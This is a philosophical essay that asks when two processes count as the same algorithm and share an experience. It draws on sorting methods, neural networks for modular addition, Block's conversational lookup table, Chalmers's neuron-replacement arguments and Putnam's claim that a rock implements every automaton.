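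A more detailed record creates the opposite problem. When Ann swaps the 2 with its neighbours, her row goes from 3, 4, 2, 1 to 3, 2, 4, 1 and then to 2, 3, 4, 1. A computer that sets the 2 aside and copies the 4 and then the 3 one place to the right goes through 3, 4, 4, 1 and 3, 3, 4, 1 instead. If every change in memory counts as an output, these are different processes, but most programmers would call both insertion sort.

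So someone has to decide how much of the trace to count. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces. On this definition, two differently written programs that both return the true-or-false value they receive can express the same algorithm. The definition gives a clear answer once people agree on what counts as a step of execution, but a different account of steps can give different traces.

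The reply also weakens the appeal of the output-correlation criterion, which was that one could apply it without looking inside the process. Each extra piece of the trace that counts as output brings the criterion closer to step equivalence, and if the whole trace counts, the two standards are the same.

### From insertion sort to merge sort in small steps

Requiring the steps to match doesn't avoid the decision either, because people disagree about how finely to describe the steps. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass and colleagues give an example that uses both sorting methods. After an exam, Andreas Blass splits the papers into piles of about three to five, sorts each pile alphabetically by insertion, then merges the piles in pairs until only one is left.

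The piles can be any convenient size. The procedure is merge sort if each pile holds one paper, because there is nothing to insert, and insertion sort if a single pile holds all the papers, because there is nothing to merge. The sizes in between give a chain of procedures, and some people have the intuition that no two neighbours in the chain are really different algorithms.

Suppose there are 1,024 papers in exactly reverse order:

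| Papers in each pile | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 (merge sort) | 5,120 |
| 2 | 5,120 |
| 4 | 5,632 |
| 32 | 18,432 |
| 256 | 131,584 |
| 1,024 (insertion sort) | 523,776 |

Going from piles of one to piles of two changes nothing, because inserting one paper next to another takes the same comparison as merging two single papers. Later doublings make more difference, but it is hard to say which one turns merge sort into a different algorithm. Blass and colleagues compare this to the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. They take it as a reason to doubt that "is the same algorithm as" is a transitive relation, in which A must be the same as C if A is the same as B and B is the same as C.

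This matters for Oesterheld's argument because having the same experience *is* transitive. If none of the ten doublings changed the experience, merge sort and insertion sort would share the same one. So anyone who thinks their experiences differ has to accept that at least one small change in pile size changes the experience. The natural answer is that the experience changes by degrees, so neighbours in the chain have very similar but not identical experiences. But then a bridge needs a measure of how similar two experiences are, which a yes-or-no test for being the same algorithm can't provide.

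### Choosing a level of detail

Matching steps too strictly can also divide what people ordinarily treat as one method. Blass and colleagues describe a variant of the division version of Euclid's algorithm that replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller, above or below. Starting from 5 and 8, the usual version goes through 3 and 5, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2. The variant goes through 2 and 5, then 1 and 2. The two versions share only the first and last pairs, but people call both the Euclidean algorithm.

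They also ask whether a program that sorts numbers into descending order uses a different algorithm from one that sorts them into ascending order. One could say that both programs use the same algorithm but format the output differently, or that they apply it to different orderings. Their steps can correspond closely even though their outputs are in opposite order.

Blass and colleagues think the answer depends on what one wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program produces a long text that a second program needs as its input. We could run the first program, store the text, and then run the second. Or we could start with the second program and rerun the first whenever the second needs another character, which saves memory but can take far more time. Someone with strict limits on memory or time should treat these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of both might see only a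 detail of implementation. A mathematician using the method in a proof may care only about the idea behind it.

The purpose of a phenomenological bridge is to find processes that share an experience. The right level of detail for comparing them is the one that captures the steps that matter to experience, so we would already need to know which steps those are. We therefore can't use step equivalence to determine which processes share an experience without a prior theory of experience.

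Middelburg (2024) nevertheless tries to define algorithms precisely in *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm*. He starts from something like a flow chart and a rule that says what each operation and condition in it means. He calls this a proto-algorithm, and proposes that an algorithm is a class of equivalent proto-algorithms. He defines two equivalence relations as outer bounds, and a third between them that he thinks is likely to be appropriate. But each proto-algorithm has a list of symbols for its elementary operations and conditions. For merge sort, whoever draws the flow chart has to decide whether that list includes "merge two sorted piles" or only "compare two cards" and "move a card".

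### Matching moves

Bisimulation is another standard between matching outputs and matching every inner state. Two systems are bisimilar if, whenever either makes a visible move, the other can make the same move, and each can keep matching the other in this way from the states they reach.

Suppose one drinks machine lets a customer who has put in a coin choose tea or coffee. A second machine selects one of the two drinks at random when the coin drops, and then only that button works. Both machines allow the same two histories, a coin and then tea or a coin and then coffee. But they aren't bisimilar, because once the second machine has selected tea, it can't serve coffee, while the first machine still can after taking a coin. So bisimulation depends on the options open at each point, which a list of final results leaves out.

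Bisimulation also ignores some internal differences. If Ann starts keeping a tally of the cards she has moved but never uses it, she has more possible states than before. She still makes the same moves, so her new procedure is bisimilar to her old one, even though their states don't match one to one.

Ann and Bob never have a choice about what to do next. For systems like that, bisimulation means making the same visible moves in the same order, so the result depends on which moves we choose to treat as visible. If the only visible moves are receiving the cards and showing the final row, Ann and Bob are bisimilar. (Computer scientists call this version, which skips over hidden moves, weak bisimulation.) If every comparison is visible, they aren't bisimilar, because in the second comparison Ann compares the 2 with the 4 and Bob compares the 2 with the 1.

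### Two procedures for adding on a clock

The same difficulty comes up in neural networks, where training produces the steps and researchers have to work out afterwards what they are. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. This is clock arithmetic, in which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, but with 59 hours instead of 12.

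They described two procedures, both of which begin by placing each number on a circle. In the "clock" procedure, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. In the "pizza" procedure, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. Pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the answers are 8 and 10. The networks reduce such errors by using several circles, each with the numbers arranged differently.

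The network gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. The correct answer's score depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle under the pizza procedure, but shouldn't under the clock procedure. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values mean stronger dependence, and got 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network. So two networks can pick the same answer while their scores show that they use different procedures, and whether they are output-equivalent depends on whether the scores count as output.

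In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem gives the conditions under which one can recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on one of the circles, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues grant that the detailed circuits can be very different. They compare this to a standard method of searching a graph, which is the same whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue.

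So far, both groups could be right, since one describes the networks in more detail than the other. But a later paper by an overlapping team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes the details too. The team examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the same disc-shaped pattern in its first layer of neurons as in a pizza network. The clock network's activity also depended on the distance between the inputs, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, the differences between the two types were statistically significant but very small. The team concludes that the clock circuit, as originally described, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. If so, the networks in this well-known example may all be using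 the same procedure.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoided that uncertainty by building networks whose methods they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each method, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

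One way to compare two networks is to check whether the inner activity of each is closer to that of a variant with the same method or to that of the other network. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time, as it would be by chance, and 0 if the variant is always closer. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between the sorting and the counting methods. So networks with nearly the same outputs can differ measurably in their steps, and the size of the difference varies.

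The score doesn't settle whether the four sorting methods are one algorithm or four. They share their first stage and then check the sorted list for different properties, such as the gaps between neighbouring numbers or whether odd and even numbers alternate. Sun and Toneva argue that any useful comparison needs a chosen level of abstraction, because definitions of sameness without one give pathological results.

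## A lookup table that answers as a person would

A pair of sorting routines is a poor test of whether matching outputs guarantee matching experience, because nobody is confident that a sorting routine has any experience. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) instead pairs a person with a machine that converses just as well while doing almost no processing.

Block was attacking a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. On this definition, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks has conversational intelligence. Block imagines a huge team of programmers building a machine with that capacity. They list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's half makes sense, and record the list on tape. Block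 suggests that they write with a particular personality in mind, such as his Aunt Bertha's.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives a short exchange to show how the machine works. The judge types "It's so sunny today". The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with exactly those characters, chooses one at random, and types its second line, "Gee, the forecast was for rain." The judge answers, "Yes, I lied." The machine then finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, chooses one, and types its fourth line, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" At each turn it only compares strings of characters and copies out the next line, using no knowledge of weather or lying.

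Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree, with exactly one reply to each remark. This version suits the output-correlation criterion better, because a random choice among sensible replies wouldn't match any particular person. For the table to be output-equivalent to Bertha, each reply must be the one she would give. In Block's description, the programmers may work out her replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her.

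Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so McDermott has the table store a time for every character. Counting timing as an output therefore won't distinguish the table from Bertha, though it helped distinguish the sorting methods.

### The size of the table

Twenty-six letters, a space and three punctuation marks make 30 symbols, which can form 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, different strings of 1,000 characters. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

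Most of those strings are gibberish, and there are cheaper ways to count. In the tree version, the judge's remarks alone determine the machine's place, so if half of the characters are the judge's, 30⁵⁰⁰ entries are enough. One could also leave out implausible English. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that English carries one bit of information per character, which means that each extra character doubles the number of conversations to store. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, limits the speakers to Basic English, a vocabulary of 850 words. ("GLUT" stands for "Giant Lookup Table".)

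| What the table covers | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Every string of 1,000 characters | 10¹⁴⁷⁷ |
| The judge's 500 characters only | 3.6 × 10⁷³⁸ |
| 1,000 characters at one bit each | 10³⁰¹ |
| Twenty remarks of ten words in Basic English (Yudkowsky) | 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ |
| 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ choices for each (Block) | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

### Intelligence and experience

Block concludes that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own brilliance.

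Block adds in a note that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. He doesn't think that intelligence requires processing like ours, though. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they talked and traded with us but their minds worked by quite different mechanisms.

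A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processing. This doesn't help the output-correlation criterion. If the table's behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, it isn't output-equivalent to Bertha, and there is nothing for the criterion to explain.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, which is different from having experiences. A newborn baby would fail the Turing Test, but few people doubt that it can feel pain. Block remarks in a note that his machine has no mental states, but his argument is about intelligence. To reach a conclusion about experience, we need the further premise that a process this simple can't have experiences like Bertha's. Many people find that obvious, but a behaviourist will deny it.

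The difference is easier to establish for "experience" in the weaker sense of the data that a system has while it works. When Bertha divides 40,803 by 203 on paper, she first subtracts 406 from 408 and gets 2, which is briefly part of her data. The table goes straight from the question to "201", and nothing in it corresponds to the 2. An agent that reasoned as Bertha does and matched itself to the table would have the same trouble as with the half-sorted row of cards.

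### Whether such a table could exist

Shieber calculated how long a conversation a memorizing machine could sustain under the laws of physics. He assumed 200 spoken words a minute, with five characters to a word. If the entire universe were storage, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side), the machine would last about 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals need to travel reduces this to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length.

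Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*. He also imagines a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit inside a head.

A lookup table that can't exist won't mislead an agent, though, if the agent is trying to find itself in the physical world rather than define a word. The mailing-list post *Re: PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table* (Porter, 1997) compares passing the Turing Test to making the mercury rise in a thermometer. Rising mercury is good evidence of heat, even though being hot isn't the same as making mercury rise. Similarly, a long match between a process's outputs and Bertha's replies might be good evidence that the process works somewhat as she does, because a table of all the memorized replies wouldn't fit in the universe.

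This supports the output-correlation criterion as a rule of thumb. The support is strongest for complicated programs and disappears for simple ones, whose tables need little storage. As Yudkowsky points out, a programmer can replace multiplication of the numbers from 1 to 100 with 10,000 stored products. The rule also depends on what physics the agent considers possible. An agent that gives some probability to worlds with far more storage than ours can't ignore the table in those worlds.

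One might instead amend the criterion to exclude any process whose size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block considers the same amendment to his opponents' definition of intelligence and replies that this gives up the main point, because it places a condition on the inside of the machine.

### The work that went into the table

A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that behaves like a human but isn't conscious, and the table looks like an example. Yudkowsky asks where the table came from. Hardly any of the possible tables would produce a human conversation, so something must have selected this one. The obvious method is to take a full description of a human brain and compute its response to every possible input. Those computations would create a vast number of people, some in extreme pain. The finished table is then like a mobile phone, which can produce talk about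 consciousness because a conscious person is on the other end of the line.

Block had already considered a similar comparison with a two-way radio. He noted that a person who answers over a radio has to hear the question, whereas the makers of the table finished their work before the conversation began.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the consciousness is in the table, either. If someone drew the right table by pure chance from a bin of all possible tables, he thinks it wouldn't be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. (Roland, a reader of the post, answered that he had no problem with a conscious table.)

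His reply therefore explains why the table talks about experience, but if it is right, the output-correlation criterion counts experiences that never occur. Suppose that the builders simulate Bertha once for each possible conversation. Later, a thousand judges type the same questions about her toothache and get the same groans from the table. On Yudkowsky's account, any pain occurred while the builders were simulating her. The criterion counts a thousand further instances of Bertha, so an agent that used it to find suffering would put effort into stopping conversations in which nobody suffers.

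McDermott questions whether people have to work out the replies. A computer might start with a program that models a human mind and apply rules that turn programs into faster equivalents, until only a table is left. The table would be an optimized version of the model. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the model, and that we therefore can't rule out that it is intelligent.

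The weak point of McDermott's argument is the claim that the rules preserve mental states. Suppose a rule replaces a program that sorts four different cards with a list of the 24 possible starting orders and the final row for each. The rule produces the same list from insertion sort and merge sort, and the list contains no comparisons. If such rules preserve only outputs, then claiming that they also preserve mental states assumes that mental states depend only on outputs. McDermott's argument is stronger as a reply to Block's quick dismissal than as a reason to think that the table has a mind. It also requires only that the model account for the properties of a mind other than experience.

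### Intuitions about very large things

Perhaps we shouldn't trust the intuition that the table has no experiences. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, calls intuition an unreliable guide to what can have experiences. It also seems strange that 10¹¹ neurons produce experience, but they do. Block reports a related objection from the philosopher William Lycan, who points out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, the molecules bouncing around you wouldn't look like part of a mind.

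Block accepts that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate, but he says his verdict on the table comes specifically from the simplicity of its processing. This explanation seems right but incomplete. When the judge makes 50 remarks, the tree version follows 50 branches, no matter how many others the programmers have stored.

McDermott thinks the proper comparison is between a person and the whole table, not just the lookup program. But any one conversation uses almost none of the table, and the unused entries affect only what the machine *would* have said if the judge had typed something else. It is hard to judge by imagining the table whether those entries could contribute to an experience, and opinions differ. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (Julian, 2026) makes the claim stated in its title.

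### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers tries to get past the clash of intuitions with an argument about gradual change. He argues that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organization at a fine enough grain. He defines functional organization as the number of components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on the inputs.

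Suppose a silicon copy of Chalmers has the same organization as he does but no experiences. Surgeons could turn him into the copy by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same local job. His experience would either vanish suddenly when they replaced a single neuron or fade gradually.

Suppose the experience fades, and let Joe be a system about halfway along. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a faint twinge. Joe is still conscious and reasons as well as Chalmers does, yet is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that the experience never faded.

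He has a second argument for the case in which the copy sees blue where he sees red. If his brain is replaced with silicon a tenth at a time, there must be two successive stages between which the experience differs noticeably. He imagines surgeons installing the silicon version of the tenth that differs between those stages as a backup, with a switch between it and the neurons. Flipping the switch back and forth should make an apple he is looking at change from red to blue and back. But his organization stays the same throughout, so he behaves as usual and notices nothing.

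Chalmers offers these as plausibility arguments, not proofs. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that the second result is absurd, because introspection could well miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain were exactly the same. Chalmers also says that if someone performed the experiment, the subject would report a constant shade of red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But the subject would give the same report if the experience were switching unnoticed, so the report isn't evidence for one hypothesis over the other. Mogensen, in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that one can resist the fading argument if consciousness has vague boundaries and conscious neural activity has a certain holistic structure.

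Even if both arguments succeed, they apply only to systems that share their fine-grained organization. Chalmers describes the right grain as one fine enough to determine behaviour, but taken literally this is too coarse. If Bertha's state and the judge's remarks together determine her replies, we can group all of her brain states that would lead to the same future replies, and do the same with positions in Block's tree. Bertha and the table then each have a single component, with the same states and the same transitions. This description determines their behaviour, so the principle would imply that any two output-equivalent systems have the same experiences. The replacement argument doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because every step in it preserves the relations between individual neurons.

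### Replacing a brain with tables

Chalmers requires only that each chip have the right inputs and outputs, so surgeons could replace every neuron with a chip that contains a lookup table. A simplified neuron with ten on-off inputs and no memory needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. If the neuron has a memory, the table must also look up its current state and supply the next one. A brain made of 10¹¹ of these small tables would have the same neural organization as the original, so Chalmers's argument covers it.

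The difficulty begins when one table replaces several neurons. Suppose three units together detect whether exactly one of two lamps is on. The first fires if at least one lamp is on, and the second fires if both are. The third fires if the first does and the second doesn't. We can replace each unit with a table of four rows and keep the connections between them, or we can replace all three with a single table of four rows that goes directly from the lamps to the answer. With both lamps on, the first two units fire in the original circuit, and so do their separate replacements. Nothing in the single table corresponds to either event. Chalmers's procedure avoids this loss because, when he replaces two neighbouring neurons, he simplifies the connection between the chips but keeps it.

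Suppose the surgeons nevertheless turn all of Bertha's visual areas into one table. The rest of her brain receives the same signals it would have received without the surgery, and she says the apple is bright red. If her experience of colour has faded, she is in Joe's position, since the parts of her brain that reason about what she sees are untouched. Anyone who finds Joe's case implausible therefore has some reason to think that her experience of colour survives.

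The reason is weaker for Bertha than it was for Joe. Chalmers grants that people who deny their own blindness can be badly wrong about their experience, but sets them aside because their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired. Joe's mechanisms have the same organization as the original's, but Bertha's don't, since it is reasonable to count her visual areas among the mechanisms that form her beliefs about colour.

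The argument fails once a table takes over the areas that form judgments. Joe was implausible because he was a rational, conscious being who was so wrong about himself. If judgment requires inner states that the table lacks, the new system's "bright red" isn't a judgment, so it can't be a mistaken one. A behaviourist would say that the system still judges, but that assumes the point at issue.

The switching argument fails to cover a single lookup table for a different reason. Chalmers limits each swap to perhaps 20 or 25 per cent of the brain, because a larger one might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Swaps of that size could at best turn a brain into four or five large tables that exchange signals. Combining two tables that each cover a quarter of the brain would replace half of it at once, and the last step, to a single table, would replace all of it.

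Mallah recounts in *The partial brain thought experiment* that the philosopher Mark Bishop argued that the gradual argument also applies to new parts that have the right activity without the right causal relations, such as parts that fire at times recorded in advance. If it is enough that Bertha behaves normally and notices nothing, then her experience should survive this replacement too, and a recording of a brain would be conscious. Someone who extends the argument to tables can resist that conclusion by pointing out that a table would have responded correctly to other inputs, while the recording wouldn't, but that makes the experience depend on rows that nobody looks up.

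Some tables keep more of the inner process than Block's does. Corbin's mailing-list post *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups* (2008) describes one that uses a system's entire current state as the address of its next state. His example is Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to their own state and that of their eight neighbours. A table for one cell needs 2⁹ = 512 rows, while one for every state of a ten-by-ten board needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

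Corbin thinks that such a table wouldn't be conscious even if the computation it replaced was. Chalmers's definition seems to favour the opposite answer, provided that the machine writes out each board in full, because changing one cell then changes the address and so changes the next board exactly as the rules of Life require. Chalmers also allows that a system might have experiences if a single worker ran it from written records of each component's state. Block's table records only a position in a tree of conversations, not the states of Bertha's neurons. To recover those states from the position, one would need an interpretation map that did all the computing itself.

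## Rocks, calculators and the choice of what counts as an output

A program's output is a number or a word, while a machine produces a voltage or a pattern of lit segments. Comparing the two requires an interpretation map, and different maps can give different answers about whether the same machine runs the program.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. They are identical, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5. For 2 − 7, the ordinary one shows −5 and the foreign one shows 5.

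If a minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two calculators run different algorithms. But perhaps the foreigners write "−5" for the number we write as "5". Then the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact makes one of these readings correct. There are just two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs. As with the contrary device and Ann's parity program, the correlation between the calculators' results is −1 on one reading and +1 on the other.

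If the foreigners apply their convention to the whole machine, including the keys, it multiplies correctly but adds wrongly. To add two and three, they press −2 + −3. An ordinary calculator would show −5, so theirs shows 5, which they read as minus five. To multiply two by three, they press −2 × −3, and the machine shows −6, which they correctly read as six. With our convention, the machine gets both operations wrong. So no single convention, applied throughout, turns it into an ordinary calculator.

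This weakens MacAskill's claim that the choice of reading is arbitrary, because a simple rule about maps excludes the reading on which the machines differ only in notation. But someone still has to adopt the rule, because a keypad and a display are different parts of a machine and physics doesn't require a mark to mean the same thing on both.

### One device, two logic gates

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives an example that doesn't depend on reversing a sign. A device has two input wires and one output wire. A voltage counts as low (L) between 0 and 3 volts, medium (M) between 4 and 6, and high (H) between 7 and 10. The device puts out a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise.

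To treat this as a logic gate, we have to sort the three levels into two digits. If high is 1 and low is 0, medium could count as either.

| Inputs | Output | If medium counts as 0 | If medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, M | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, L | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M, H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
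| M, L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L, H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If medium voltage counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If medium counts as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. The two groupings describe the same voltages on the same wire, but their output digits agree for only two of the nine pairs of input voltages, and the correlation between them is 0.125 if the pairs come up equally often.

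Shagrir describes a similar device that is an OR gate if medium counts as 1 but an XOR gate (1 when exactly one input is 1) if medium counts as 0. If both devices receive the same two inputs and medium counts as 0, the pair adds two binary digits. The AND gate gives the left-hand digit of the sum and the XOR gate gives the right-hand digit, so two high inputs produce high and medium, or "10", which is two in binary. If medium counts as 1, the same voltages represent "11", and the machine is a pair of OR gates that always give the same output.

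Shagrir accepts that the device implements both an AND gate and an OR gate, but he argues that what it *computes* depends partly on what its voltages represent. If low and medium voltages both stand for zero, we should classify it as an AND gate. An agent looking for itself in the world can't easily use this answer, because a phenomenological bridge is supposed to help it work out, among other things, what its own physical states represent.

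The device's surroundings can sometimes determine the grouping instead. Suppose the output wire leads to a lamp that comes on only above 6.5 volts, which happens only when both inputs are high. Counting medium inputs as 1 no longer gives a gate, because two 1s would light the lamp if both were high but not if both were medium, so only the AND grouping works. With a lamp that comes on above 3.5 volts, only the OR grouping works. But someone could still swap the labels. If a high input and a lit lamp both count as 0 and everything else counts as 1, the 6.5-volt lamp's output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, as in an OR gate.

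### A rock that sorts cards

So far, each machine has had only a few plausible maps. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that without limits on the maps, every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before criticizing it.

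Take an automaton that alternates only between two states, A and B, and a rock that lies on a table from noon. Let s₁ be the range of total physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range for the next minute, and so on up to s₄. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in the same total state twice, because it is always exposed to changing gravity and radiation from outside. The four ranges therefore don't overlap.

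We can define a physical state *a* as "being in s₁ or s₃" and a physical state *b* as "being in s₂ or s₄". Over the four minutes, the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*. If *a* maps to A and *b* maps to B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton requires.

The same method works for longer runs and more complicated automata. It also works for Ann's insertion sort and Bob's merge sort, because each took the cards 4, 3, 2, 1 through four rows.

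| Time | Rock | Two-state automaton | Ann's insertion sort | Bob's merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | 3 4 2 1 | 3 4 2 1 |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | 2 3 4 1 | 3 4 1 2 |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

During the same four minutes, the rock sorts the cards by insertion under one map and by merging under another. If people can choose any map, comparing inner states is no stricter than comparing outputs.

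States like "being in s₁ or s₃" look contrived, and some critics reject the argument for that reason. Chalmers does not reject it on that ground, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule the contrived ones out. He thinks the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs. Searle concluded that computation is something observers assign to the world rather than an intrinsic feature of it. Shagrir notes that Searle didn't prove the claim about walls and thought a tighter definition of computation could block it.

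### Systems with the right behaviour

A rock doesn't respond to typed numbers, so it can't count as implementing a machine that does. Putnam accepted that people can't map inputs and outputs as freely as inner states, because their purposes limit what counts as either. For automata with inputs and outputs, he concluded more narrowly that any system with the right behaviour implements the automaton, whatever happens inside the system. The method is the same as for the rock. Someone works out which inner states the automaton would go through on the inputs it receives, then pairs them one by one with the states the system actually goes through.

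Chalmers illustrates the result with two automata. One prints 0 for every number it receives. The other exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. Putnam's argument implies that the first automaton also tests for primes, though most people would say it doesn't.

Putnam was arguing against functionalism. If having a mind means implementing the right automaton, and everything with the right behaviour implements that automaton, then having a mind just means having the right behaviour. Putnam wrote that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

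Putnam's result would help defenders of the output-correlation criterion. If he is right, any process with the right outputs also goes through the right steps under some map, so a test of steps wouldn't exclude anything that a test of outputs lets in. But "going through the right steps" would then no longer mean much.

### States and inputs that didn't occur

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock follows the automaton's path on only one occasion. Implementation requires that whenever the system is in a state that maps to A, it goes into a state that maps to B, however it got into the first state. If someone had put a heater next to the rock at 12:01, the rock might have gone into a state outside all of Putnam's ranges.

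The mapping must also cover states that the automaton has but didn't enter. Suppose it has two further states, C and D, which lead to each other. A run that starts from A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's map doesn't pair them with any state of the rock. Nothing about the rock makes it true that it would have gone to D if it had been in C.

Chalmers then shows that the rock can easily meet both demands if it has a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive readings map to A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, they map to C, D, C, D. The clock keeps running whatever the weather, so the sequence is reliable. The dial is at 1, but if it had been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D and back, as the automaton requires. More dial positions handle automata with more separate sequences of states. Chalmers therefore concedes that any system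 with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and marks on a rock may be enough for a dial.

Chalmers doesn't think this threatens the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, because automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so from any starting point the automaton follows a single path that ends in a loop. A wind-up toy could follow that path. A person would have acted differently if the world had been different, and Chalmers thinks any description of a mind has to include this.

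When an automaton takes inputs, its possible paths branch, and the mapping must also hold for inputs that didn't occur. The clock and dial fail this test because they go through the same states whatever anyone types. But Chalmers finds a way around this too. Suppose the box that prints 0 also keeps a list of every number it has received. If someone types 7, the list reads "7", and we map that physical state to the state the prime tester would be in after receiving 7. If they had typed 9 instead, the list would have read "9", and we would map that to the prime tester's state after 9. Each possible history of inputs leaves a different list, so no physical state has to map to two different states of the automaton. If we add a dial to cover any states that no history reaches, the box implements the prime tester.

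Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but thinks he must accept it for automata of this kind. It almost fully restores Putnam's collapse, because two people who behave alike would have the same mental states if each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in their pocket. The result may also apply to lookup tables, since a position in a tree of conversations records everything the judge has typed.

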